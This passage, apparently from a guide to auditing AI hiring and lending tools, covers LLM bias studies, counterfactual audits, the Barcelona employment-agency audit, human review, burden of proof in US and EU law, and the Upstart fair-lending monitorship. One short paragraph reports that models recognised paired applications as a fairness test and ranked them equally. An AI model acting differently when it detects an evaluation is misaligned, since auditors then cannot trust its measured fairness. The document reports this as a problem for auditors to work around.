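Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked fourteen models whether to invite candidates to a phone interview for real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates with identical qualifications, one with a typically white name and one with a typically Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, inviting only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. On sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

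Keita and colleagues found the opposite for women when they asked about pay. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and prompted five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

The men's and women's versions differed in their descriptive wording as well as in names, titles and pronouns. A man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic", because the researchers wanted to imitate how people often describe candidates. They ran a further test on 300 résumés to separate the two influences. The wording affected the estimate in all eight combinations tested. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four, where they explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.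 An auditor who wants to know whether a tool reacts to sex alone should keep the wording the same in both versions.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found very little difference in how newer models treated demographic groups. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction. The researchers used only twelve basic profiles for each type of decision, so the result may not hold for very different applicants.

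Morla and colleagues tested four models on profiles from the same collection. In four of their hiring set-ups, profiles with names typical of white men got the lowest scores, but the differences were much smaller than the ordinary variation between repeat runs.

Keita and colleagues summarise earlier tests that add to the disagreement. In a 2025 test, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés, rating women higher and Black men lower. In another, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail about the employer, and interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) compared twelve model versions across 40 occupations and found persistent bias related to educational background, which a test that varies only names would not examine.

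These researchers used different models, signals and questions, so their results can all be right. A model might invite women slightly more often and still suggest lower salaries for them. A published test of a model is therefore weak evidence about an employer's tool, even if the tool runs on that model, because the employer's own instructions, job descriptions and cut-off could all change the result. Gao and colleagues point out that a preference for either group fails the requirement of equal treatment, so an auditor should not dismiss a gap just because it favours a group that has usually been disadvantaged.

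Vohra and Ravikiran's work contains two practical warnings:

- **Order matters.** When models ranked four candidates, being listed first was worth about 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect the researchers measured. The auditor should put each group in each position equally often.
- **The groups must get the same applications.** A change in the wording of the instructions seemed to put Black applicants 0.32 points behind. The researchers then noticed that the Black names in that part of the test were on weaker applications. After they corrected for this, the difference was 0.01.

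Researchers found that models gave equal ranks to applications shown side by side when they differed only in the candidate's race or only in a hobby. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. Auditors can avoid this problem by submitting the applications separately.

### Auditing individual decisions

A paired test uses invented or altered applications to look for a general pattern. The same idea can also help identify real people whom the tool may have treated unlawfully. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes taking each past decision, replacing the person's protected characteristics and close proxies with those of the favoured group, and scoring the case again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, someone should review the original decision.

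In one example, the model gave a woman over 40 from an ethnic minority a score of 28.1 and rejected her. With her sex, age and race changed, she scored 66.3 and passed. The method also attributed 9.83 points of the difference to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race, which add up to only 21.5 of the 38.2 points. Barach calculates this breakdown from a simplified copy of the model, so an auditor should trust it less than the two scores.

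Barach trained both of the audited models rather than testing a real hiring tool. The main dataset, Adult, comes from the US census, and the model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The other dataset contains COMPAS scores for the risk of reoffending. Barach gave both models protected characteristics as inputs, which few employers would knowingly do.

In the Adult test set of 14,653 people, roughly 130 (0.9 percent) were rejected but would have passed with the favoured characteristics. Barach reports that reading the 5 percent of cases with the largest change in score would find 55 percent of these people, compared with 6 percent for a random selection. But an auditor who has both scores for everyone already knows which rejections would change and can read those 130 files directly. The reported accuracy of 0.963, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, has the same weakness,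 because the warning signal and the "correct" answer come from the same pair of scores.

In the Adult results, replacing the characteristics lowered men's scores by 7.49 points on average. This is puzzling, because almost nobody's score should fall if the replacements were the most favourable values, as Barach describes. Anyone who uses the method should first check what the replacement values are.

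The procedure applies to hiring better than the figures do. It needs only one extra query for each logged decision, and it gives a rejected applicant something specific to contest. But if a tool never receives an applicant's sex, the auditor has to decide which other details to replace. A name is easy to change, but changing a women's college, a career break and a part-time job together may produce an unrealistic applicant, and the break may be relevant to some jobs. Any details the auditor leaves unchanged can also preserve a disadvantage. When Barach reversed every decision that the method flagged in the Adult data, women's impact ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8.

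Ferrara offers a way to detect biases that cancel each other out in the pass rates. The auditor first calculates how much each input contributed to each person's score, then uses a second program to predict people's sex from those contributions alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the tool treats women and men differently in some way. The auditor must then find out which inputs are responsible.

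### The Barcelona Activa audit

All of these tests concern software. An audit of Barcelona's public employment service shows how much can happen around it. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each recording one candidate considered for one vacancy. The city's development agency, Barcelona Activa, finds candidates for employers with a commercial search platform called TalentClue. The process has seven stages:

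1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters, which nobody records.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, which offers sex and age among its filters.
5. TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the agency keeps no record of who was left out.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist, without written criteria or reasons.
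7. The employer interviews people and decides, and the agency does not systematically collect the outcomes.

Overall, women did about as well as men. They were 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those recorded as hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job and candidate seemed to differ from this overall pattern.

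| Comparison with men | Group's rate | Men's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, jobs under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Women, jobs at €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Women, jobs over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Women, part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Women, full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Women aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |
| Non-binary candidates | 3.51% | 11.89% | 0.295 |

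Women's disadvantage was concentrated in full-time and better-paid work. The vacancies matched to women also had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average, and there was a gap in 15 of 20 sectors. People over 55 did not appear in the data, although they made up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. They may not have registered, or analysts or someone else may have removed them from the dataset.

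The figure for non-binary candidates comes from only 285 entries. About ten led to a shortlist, compared with 34 at the men's rate. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Galdón-Clavell adds that the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers. This is weak evidence, because the agency forwarded only about 0.5 percent of Spanish candidates. At that rate, 285 entries would produce no forwarded candidates nearly a quarter of the time.

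The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from roughly 18 to 9 percent. Halving everyone's rate would only have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the candidates, the vacancies or the analysts' habits. Because of these changes, a ratio calculated over all five years, such as the 0.786, may not describe how the agency worked at the end.

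Gaps in the data limit what the audit can establish. According to the paper, 24 percent of records lack the candidate's gender, but it also counts more than 240,000 men and 240,000 women. These figures are hard to reconcile if both refer to entries, because the counts would leave only about 3 percent of entries without a recorded gender. The dataset has no information on skills or experience, so the auditors could not compare equally qualified candidates. The same person can also appear in many entries, which may make the results look more certain than they are.

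TalentClue's maker did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks people. Without that information or the analysts' search terms, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the software, the analysts or the mix of candidates, as Galdón-Clavell accepts. Even so, a few cheap tests could have narrowed down the cause. An auditor could have added matched profiles of women and men to a test copy of the platform and run the same searches on both sets. Several analysts could also have prepared shortlists for the same vacancy.

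Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, the audit firm whose method the study used. The paper recommends that deployers monitor their systems continuously with help from outside evaluators, a service that a firm like Eticas could sell. The EU funded the study through a research project, and the paper states the limits of its data, but it would be better if someone without that commercial interest could repeat the analysis.

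### Testing human review

Deployers often say that a person makes the final decision. An auditor can test how that person affects the decisions, starting with existing records. Suppose a different employer's tool recommends interviewing 200 of 700 men and 200 of 700 women, and recruiters are allowed to overrule it.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the tool | 200 | 200 |
| Rejected by recruiters despite the recommendation | 10 | 30 |
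| Invited by recruiters without a recommendation | 50 | 20 |
| Invited in the end | 240 | 190 |

The tool recommended women and men at the same rate, but the recruiters' changes reduced the women's rate to 0.79 times the men's. An audit of the tool alone would have missed this. The auditor should then read the files of the 50 men and 20 women whom the recruiters advanced without the tool's recommendation, looking for reasons the recruiters applied to only one sex.

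If recruiters almost never overrule the tool, the tool may be very good, or the recruiters may not be checking its scores. The auditor can find out by adding 20 strong test applications with scores that are far too low. If recruiters reject 18 of them, their review offers applicants little protection.

An experiment can measure the tool's influence on recruiters more directly. The auditor gives recruiters a set of past applications, randomly choosing which ones show the tool's score. No recruiter sees the same application both ways. If women do worse than men only when the score is visible, the recruiters are passing on the tool's bias. If women do equally badly without it, the disparity comes from the recruiters or the applications.

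In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with 528 people recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. In some rounds, participants also saw recommendations they believed came from an AI system.

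When participants selected candidates for high-status jobs without recommendations, they chose more white than non-white candidates about 49 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when the system recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only the non-white candidates. More moderate bias moved the figure to 75 or 25 percent, depending on which group it favored. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

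Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who accepted both recommendations and added another qualified candidate automatically favoured the recommended group by two to one. The 90 percent figure therefore does not mean that 90 percent of the people chosen were white. The experiment shows that people under time pressure can easily adopt a system's bias. But an employer's own staff may behave differently, because the participants were not choosing real colleagues and most were probably not professional recruiters.

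Professional recruiters in Denmark seem to have reduced the gender gap that an AI system's suggestions alone would have produced. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 searches at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where recruiters could look at the system's suggestions or skip them. If recruiters had contacted the system's top suggestions, a woman's CV would have been 0.70 times as likely to be selected as a man's. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters searched alone and 0.85 when they looked at the suggestions and then searched as well.

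This result also needs some caution, because recruiters decided when to look at the suggestions, partly according to how hard the job was to fill, so the three figures cover different kinds of job. The ratios also do not account for who was qualified, and Kaya works for Jobindex. The contrast with the American experiment is still informative. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and sex, and its recruiters looked at more than 100 CVs per job on average. Human review probably helps most when people have the time and freedom to look beyond the tool's suggestions, and an auditor can check whether a deployer gives them both.

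### Choosing tests on a limited budget

The cheapest first step is to count how many women and men remain after each stage, because the employer should already have the data. If a gap between women and men appears in the tool's scores, the auditor should spend its money on paired tests and on varying inputs suspected of causing the gap, such as career breaks. If the gap appears after the recruiters' review, the auditor should instead examine the cases where recruiters overrode the tool.

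Testing software costs much less than testing people. Morla and colleagues say their whole benchmark costs less than ten dollars per model to run, although writing realistic applications takes time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like the one in the paired example, an auditor would need about 1,200 pairs, or 2,400 applications. Sending these to a tool might take an afternoon, but recruiters spending five minutes on each would need 200 hours. Auditors should therefore run an experiment with recruiters only once the records suggest that it is worth doing, and should concentrate on borderline applications, where advice is most likely to change the decision.

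A small employer should usually start with the paired test, because it has too few real applicants for reliable outcome figures, but the auditor can create as many test applications as the tool will accept.

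## Deciding whether a difference is justified, and who must prove it

Women pass the example employer's screening at 57 percent of the men's rate, and tests of the tool may have traced part of the gap to a penalty for career breaks. Whether the employer has broken the law depends on whether it can justify the penalty and the cut-off. The evidence is often incomplete, so a case can depend on the *burden of proof*, the rule that decides which party loses if neither proves a point.

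### The order of proof in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, sets out three steps for indirect discrimination in employment:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disadvantage based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
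3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The applicant must identify a particular practice, so separate figures for the score, the cut-off and the recruiters' review are helpful. The statute makes an exception for decision processes whose elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". A model in which hundreds of inputs interact might qualify.

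These steps apply only to indirect discrimination. If a paired test shows that the tool lowers scores for women's names, the employer cannot use business necessity as a defense.

JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company could not show that either was related to doing the work. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required employers only to produce some evidence of a business reason, which the workers then had to disprove. In 1991, Congress returned the full burden of proving the justification to employers.

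Evidence that a score predicts good work may not justify a particular cut-off. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court considered a Philadelphia transit authority's requirement that aspiring police officers run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Almost 60 percent of men passed, but only 12 percent of women. The court held that a cut-off must reflect the minimum needed to do the job successfully. The authority won in 2002, after it showed that people who passed the run had success rates of 70 to 90 percent on the job's physical standards, compared with 5 to 20 percent for those who failed. Other American courts have been less strict, but the example employer would be wise to have similar evidence for its cut-off of 80.

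The third step is disputed too. The Office of Legal Counsel argued in its June 2026 opinion that applicants need specific evidence of an available, "equally effective" alternative. Some courts have used the same phrase, but one explained that it means "equivalent, comparable, or commensurate, rather than identical". Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the opinion does not change Title VII or existing precedent.

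### The order of proof in Europe

Under the European Union's equality directives, the claimant first establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The respondent must then prove that there was none. If the claim is about a neutral rule, the respondent can instead show that the rule pursues a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. This test goes back to *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), in which a German department store had excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme.

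In Europe, the search for alternatives is part of the necessity test, so the respondent must do much of what American law requires of the claimant. In *Kalliri* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Greek rule that police recruits must be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. Greece said the police needed physically capable officers. The court replied that fitness does not necessarily depend on height, and that tests of physical ability could achieve the same aim with less disadvantage to women.

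Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that people can hardly tell whether an opaque AI system has discriminated against them. The Court of Justice has dealt with similar problems in cases about human decisions. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements that workers could not understand. The court held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate.

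In *Meister* (2012), an employer twice rejected a woman of Russian origin for a job without interviewing her. The court held that she had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to give any information could be one of the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. So a company's refusal to explain its tool may count against it, though the company does not automatically lose. An auditor should therefore record every request for evidence and every refusal.

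Trade secrecy does not automatically entitle a company to withhold an explanation of an automated credit decision. In a 2025 data protection case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Great Britain uses a similar two-stage burden of proof, but claimants there still have to prove the initial facts. In *Efobi v Royal Mail* (2021), a postman born in Nigeria had unsuccessfully applied for more than 30 jobs with his employer. Royal Mail did not call the people who had rejected him as witnesses. The UK Supreme Court held that the tribunal did not have to draw a conclusion from their absence.

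### What *Bridges* requires of public bodies

British public bodies also have a duty to make enquiries before anyone proves discrimination. The police force in *Bridges v South Wales Police* had breached this duty. Its defence included an officer's analysis of the alerts from its face-recognition system. But the system almost immediately deleted the images of everyone it did not match, so nobody knew how many women, or how many people from each ethnic group, had walked past the cameras. Without those totals, the force could not compare error rates between these groups.

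The police also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal accepted that this was a safeguard but held that the police still had a duty to investigate the software. A council that buys a tool to assess benefit claims therefore cannot rely only on its caseworkers' review. If the supplier refuses to share its training data, the council can run its own tests, commission independent ones or choose another product.

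### Burden of proof as a statistical test

Cen and Alur compare the burden of proof to *hypothesis testing*, in which a statistician starts with an assumption and gives it up only if the data contradict it strongly enough. An auditor can start by assuming either that a system complies or that it does not, and then look for evidence against that assumption.

The small employer's tool from the earlier example passed 15 of 50 men and 9 of 40 women, an impact ratio of 0.75. The employer passes the audit if the accuser must prove a gap, because chance could easily produce a difference this large. But it fails if it must prove that the underlying ratio is at least 0.8, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 1.53, which extends well below 0.8.

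The table applies the same requirement, a ratio of at least 0.8, whichever party has the burden of proof. A party proves its case if the whole interval lies on its side of 0.8.

| Applicants who passed | 95 percent interval for the ratio | If the accuser must prove a breach | If the deployer must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 50 men, 9 of 40 women | 0.37 to 1.53 | Deployer passes | Deployer fails |
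| 15 of 50 men, 12 of 40 women | 0.53 to 1.89 | Deployer passes | Deployer fails |
| 100 of 1,000 men, 57 of 1,000 women | 0.42 to 0.78 | Deployer fails | Deployer fails |
| 3,000 of 10,000 men, 3,000 of 10,000 women | 0.96 to 1.04 | Deployer passes | Deployer passes |

When there is little data, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof, even in the second row, where women and men passed at the same rate. The burden makes no difference when there is plenty of data and the result is clear.

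Scarce data therefore helps the deployer if the accuser must prove a breach, but hurts the deployer if it must prove its own compliance. Cen and Alur argue that if auditors presume compliance, New York City's law gives employers a reason to release as little historical data as possible, because it does not say what period the data must cover. They also criticise the city's call for a "statistically significant" audit. A significance test can only reject an assumption, so an auditor who starts by assuming that a tool is fair can never obtain a significant result confirming it.

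The comparison with courts is imperfect. In a civil case, a judge usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the 5 percent threshold statisticians usually use. A judge also considers documents and witnesses, so a woman relying on the small employer's figures might win if she also had an email in which a recruiter complained about career breaks.

### Should deployers have to prove compliance?

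The main argument for placing the burden of proof on deployers is that they choose the system and hold the records. They can also run more tests than a rejected applicant, who may know only that she was rejected. Cen and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that companies should have to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model, partly because claimants have far fewer resources.

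The main objection is that a fair deployer may be unable to prove that it is fair. Suppose a tool's true pass rate is 30 percent for both women and men. The employer would need about 740 applicants of each sex to have an 80 percent chance of proving a ratio of at least 0.8. Many small employers will never have that many. They might go back to informal judgement by managers, which leaves less evidence and may be more biased.

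A compromise would require deployers to produce records and explanations, and count any failure to do so against them, but not require statistical proof from those with few applicants. A small employer could comply with a paired test and a written reason for its cut-off. The European rules are fairly close to this compromise, which seems better than either extreme.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

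An auditor can search for alternatives by varying the inputs, the model and the cut-off. For each version, the auditor measures how large the group difference is and how well the tool does its job.

Suppose the example employer's recruiters can read about 157 applications. The auditor scores the same 1,000 men and 1,000 women with several versions of the tool. Independent experts judge which applicants are suitable without seeing names or scores. The figures are invented.

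| Version | Men who passed | Women who passed | Impact ratio | Suitable applicants among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool, cut-off of 80 | 100 | 57 | 0.57 | 110 of 157 (70 percent) |
| Current tool, cut-off of 70 | 283 | 192 | 0.68 | 285 of 475 (60 percent) |
| No penalty for career breaks | 87 | 70 | 0.80 | 109 of 157 (69 percent) |
| New model that scores a short written task | 82 | 75 | 0.91 | 101 of 157 (64 percent) |

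The auditor can plot each version on a chart, with the group difference on one axis and the share of suitable applicants on the other. Lowering the cut-off to 70 is worse on both measures than removing the career-break penalty. None of the remaining three versions beats another on both, so they form a *Pareto frontier*. Among these three, a version with a smaller group difference also has a smaller share of suitable applicants.

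Removing the career-break penalty means losing one of 110 suitable applicants, a difference that could easily be an error by the experts, so the employer would struggle to justify keeping the penalty. The written task means losing nine. The remaining 101 suitable applicants are plenty if the employer has 12 vacancies, but if it has 100 vacancies, it may have good reason to refuse.

The result also depends on how the auditor measures usefulness. The cut-off of 70 does poorly on the table's measure, because only 60 percent of those who passed were suitable, but 285 suitable people pass instead of 110. If the employer mainly wants to avoid missing good applicants and can do three times as much reading, this may be the best version. The employer should therefore state its aim before it sees the results.

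An auditor who tries hundreds of versions will find some that look good by chance, so the chosen version needs a further test on applicants whose data was not used in the search. The auditor should also check that this version does not create a new disadvantage for another group, such as older applicants.

### The Upstart lending review

Upstart, an American company, uses AI to assess and price consumer loans, based partly on borrowers' education. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this could disadvantage borrowers of colour. The three organisations appointed a law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor, and it worked with statisticians and modelling experts.

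Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of four public reports, describes the firm's search, as monitor, for a less discriminatory alternative to Upstart's model. The firm had found that Black applicants' impact ratio was below 0.90, its chosen warning threshold. It assumed, without checking, that the model served a legitimate business need, then tried many combinations of the existing inputs and different training settings.

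Two of the resulting models received most of the attention:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratios | Improved for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | Up 3.7 percent | Up 10.5 percent |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | Down 3.6 percent | Down 12.2 percent |

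The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, which the monitor knew was false. They also leave out people the models would reject who would have repaid.

To decide how much extra error was acceptable, the monitor measured how much the error of Upstart's own model varied across samples of data. The average error was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction (a 68 percent confidence interval). The monitor argued that Upstart already accepted this uncertainty when it used the model, so an alternative within the range would probably serve its needs as well. Model 2 was within the range, but Model 4 was not. Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor recommended using the method on future versions rather than adopting Model 2.

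Upstart rejected this standard. The company compares two models on the same samples and measures the difference between them directly. Like a paired test, this is more precise because the same easy and difficult cases affect both models' results. Upstart also said that lenders and investors depend on its accuracy, so even small losses of accuracy matter.

The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically detectable and still too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on data from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This is only modest support for the monitor's point, because the experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model and some information from the later loans had influenced the choice of inputs.

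Upstart seems to be right about how to measure the difference, but better measurement cannot determine how much accuracy a lender should give up. The monitor's range has a related weakness. It shrinks to about 5 points when calculated from 15 samples instead of five, but a tolerable business loss should not depend on the number of samples. Setting the limit in advance, in money or defaults, would be better. The monitor gives the example of lenders that accept up to a 5 percent fall in performance before they rebuild a model. Such a lender can hardly call the same fall unacceptable when it comes from a less discriminatory alternative.

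Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that the parties never resolved this disagreement. The monitor warned that developers tune the existing model to score well on the chosen measure, so alternatives usually score slightly worse. A company that insists on equal performance may therefore almost never adopt an alternative, however elaborate its testing. The monitor accepted that a court might still agree with Upstart.

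Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's ratio falls below 0.90. Upstart said its own approach to alternatives could substantially reduce approval gaps, but the monitor did not verify this. The monitor did not decide whether Upstart had complied with the law.

### Searching with little data or computing power

The monitor had data and cooperation from Upstart, which most claimants cannot expect. The small-model method that Cen and colleagues propose for claimants works in four steps:

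1. The claimant trains several small models on a sample of the deployer's data, and makes each put a different weight on reducing the difference in selection rates.
2. The claimant plots each model's prediction error against its group difference and draws a curve through the best ones.
3. A formula predicts where the curve would lie for a model as large as the deployer's.
4. The claimant compares the deployer's actual model with the predicted curve.

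In simplified form, the formula is:

Lowest error at group difference Δ = h(Δ) + a + b/N^α + b/D^β

Here *N* is the size of the model and *D* is the number of training examples. The function *h* gives the shape of the curve, and the claimant estimates *h*, *a*, *b*, α and β from the small models. More data or a larger model moves the whole curve down without changing its shape, so the claimant can learn something about large models from small ones.

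Suppose the deployer's model has a difference of 12 percentage points, and the curve predicts that a model of the same size could achieve the same error with a difference of 7. The claimant can argue that an alternative probably exists without building it. Cen and colleagues call their method conservative because the small models may not be the best possible ones, so the true frontier may be even further from the deployer's model. For the same reason, better alternatives may exist even when the deployer's model lies on the predicted curve.

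But the prediction is reliable only if the formula is accurate. The experiments used 10,000 invented people with 20 characteristics each, and varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. Several quite different sets of estimates for the formula's seven unknown numbers fitted the results well. A claimant who trains only seven models, the minimum, has little or nothing left to check the fit against. For now, the method seems more useful for persuading a judge to order access to the real model than for proving that an alternative exists.

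A claimant may also have the much simpler option of naming a competitor's tool as the alternative, if that tool works equally well with a smaller difference between groups.

### When correcting a gap is itself discrimination

A deployer that finds a gap cannot simply give the disadvantaged group extra points. Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also does not require employers to favour a group just because it is underrepresented.

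The city of New Haven threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared an indirect discrimination claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had directly discriminated against the candidates who would have been promoted, because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would lose such a claim. But the court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everyone.

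Timing therefore matters. The table shows how the example employer's options might fare under Title VII.

| Change | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Stop penalising career breaks for everyone, starting with the next vacancy | Usually lawful |
| Lower the cut-off for everyone, starting with the next vacancy | Usually lawful |
| Use a cut-off of 75 for women and 80 for men | Forbidden |
| Cancel last month's results because too few women passed | Risky without strong evidence that keeping them would be unlawful |
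| Train the model to reduce the gap, but never give it an applicant's sex when it scores them | Unsettled |

Defenders of the common technique in the last row can say that the finished tool applies the same rule to everyone, but critics can say that the developer chose the rule because of its effect on one sex. The Justice Department may be receptive to that criticism, because it argues that the federal guidelines on indirect discrimination pushed employers into racial discrimination.

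Upstart made a similar adjustment in lending before the monitor began testing. It groups colleges by their graduates' average income, but first adjusts the figures for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to one racial group, so that these colleges do as well on average as the others. The adjustment may remove an unfair disadvantage, but someone could challenge it because it depends on students' race.

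European law allows some *positive action*, meaning measures to help an underrepresented group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference for women that an individual man's circumstances could outweigh. An AI system that automatically adds points to every woman's score looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*. The law may also require employers to treat disabled people differently, for example by giving a blind applicant more time for a test.

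### Does an audit help or expose the deployer?

An audit can give claimants evidence they could not have gathered themselves. If the example employer's auditor finds that women pass at 57 percent of the men's rate and that removing the career-break penalty would have almost no downside, a rejected woman has strong evidence for the first and third steps of her case. If the employer keeps the penalty after receiving the report, it will also find it hard to claim that it did not know about these findings.

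Without the audit, the employer would still be liable for the same indirect discrimination, which does not require intent, and would have less chance of fixing it before someone sued. Even so, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion may complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for indirect discrimination.

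An audit can also help the deployer in court by providing the "strong basis in evidence" that New Haven lacked, which makes a correction easier to defend. Under *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), an American employer's good-faith efforts to comply with the law can protect it from punitive damages for a manager's intentional discrimination. An audit alone may not be enough to show good faith, especially if the employer ignored it.

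Passing an audit does not give a deployer immunity. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) notes that Colorado's new law dropped the defences the 2024 law would have offered deployers, but still advises employers to continue bias audits.

Some American companies have a lawyer commission the audit, hoping that legal privilege will keep the report confidential. This may work, but a company that later uses the report to defend itself usually has to disclose it, including the unfavourable parts. Lenders also have a privilege for voluntary self-tests, but only if they take appropriate corrective action when a test shows a likely violation. This privilege covers tests that create new information, such as sending in trained testers, but not statistical analysis of existing loan files.

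## Reporting the findings, correcting the system and enforcing the duty

The example employer's auditor has found that women pass at 57 percent of the men's rate and that a penalty for career breaks explains part of the gap. Whether these findings help any applicant depends on how clearly the auditor reports them and whether anyone makes the employer act.

### What a usable report states

A reader should be able to tell from the report exactly what the auditor examined. It should state at least the following:

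- the system, its version and settings, the cut-off, and the decisions the deployer used it for
- the period and the types of job covered
- where the data came from, how many people it covers, and whom the auditor left out and why
- the full criteria, the date they were fixed, and any legal assumptions behind them
- the results, with the number of people behind each percentage and the range of uncertainty
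- what the auditor could not test, and whether someone refused access
- who did the work and who paid for it
- a conclusion for each criterion and for the audit as a whole.

New York City's rules require published audit summaries to include the number of people in every category, according to the National Law Review. These numbers let outsiders repeat the calculations.

The conclusion should claim no more than the evidence supports. Suppose 1,750 people apply to an employer between March and December. Its tool passes 240 of 800 men, 216 of 800 women, and 42 of 150 people whose sex is unknown. The women's impact ratio is 0.90, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.05. The agreed criterion is an observed ratio of at least 0.80.

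The auditor could not soundly conclude that the tool is free of bias and complies with discrimination law, because they measured only one difference, in one period, at one stage of hiring. The law also covers age, disability and other characteristics, as well as the recruiters' later decisions.

A sound conclusion would be: "From March to December, version 3.1 with a cut-off of 70 met the criterion for women and men among applicants whose sex was known. The observed ratio was 0.90, but the data do not rule out an underlying ratio slightly below 0.80. With the other 150 applicants included, the observed ratio could range from 0.71 to 1.16, depending on their sex. The audit did not cover other characteristics or the recruiters' decisions."

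An audit conclusion is less useful in an advertisement when it is stated with its limits, so the auditor's contract should bar the employer from quoting it without them.

### Clean, qualified and adverse conclusions

Financial auditors have standard types of conclusion, which also suit discrimination audits.

| Conclusion | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The deployer met every criterion, and the evidence was sufficient | All cut-offs had a prior comparison of pass rates, and the ratios met the agreed limit |
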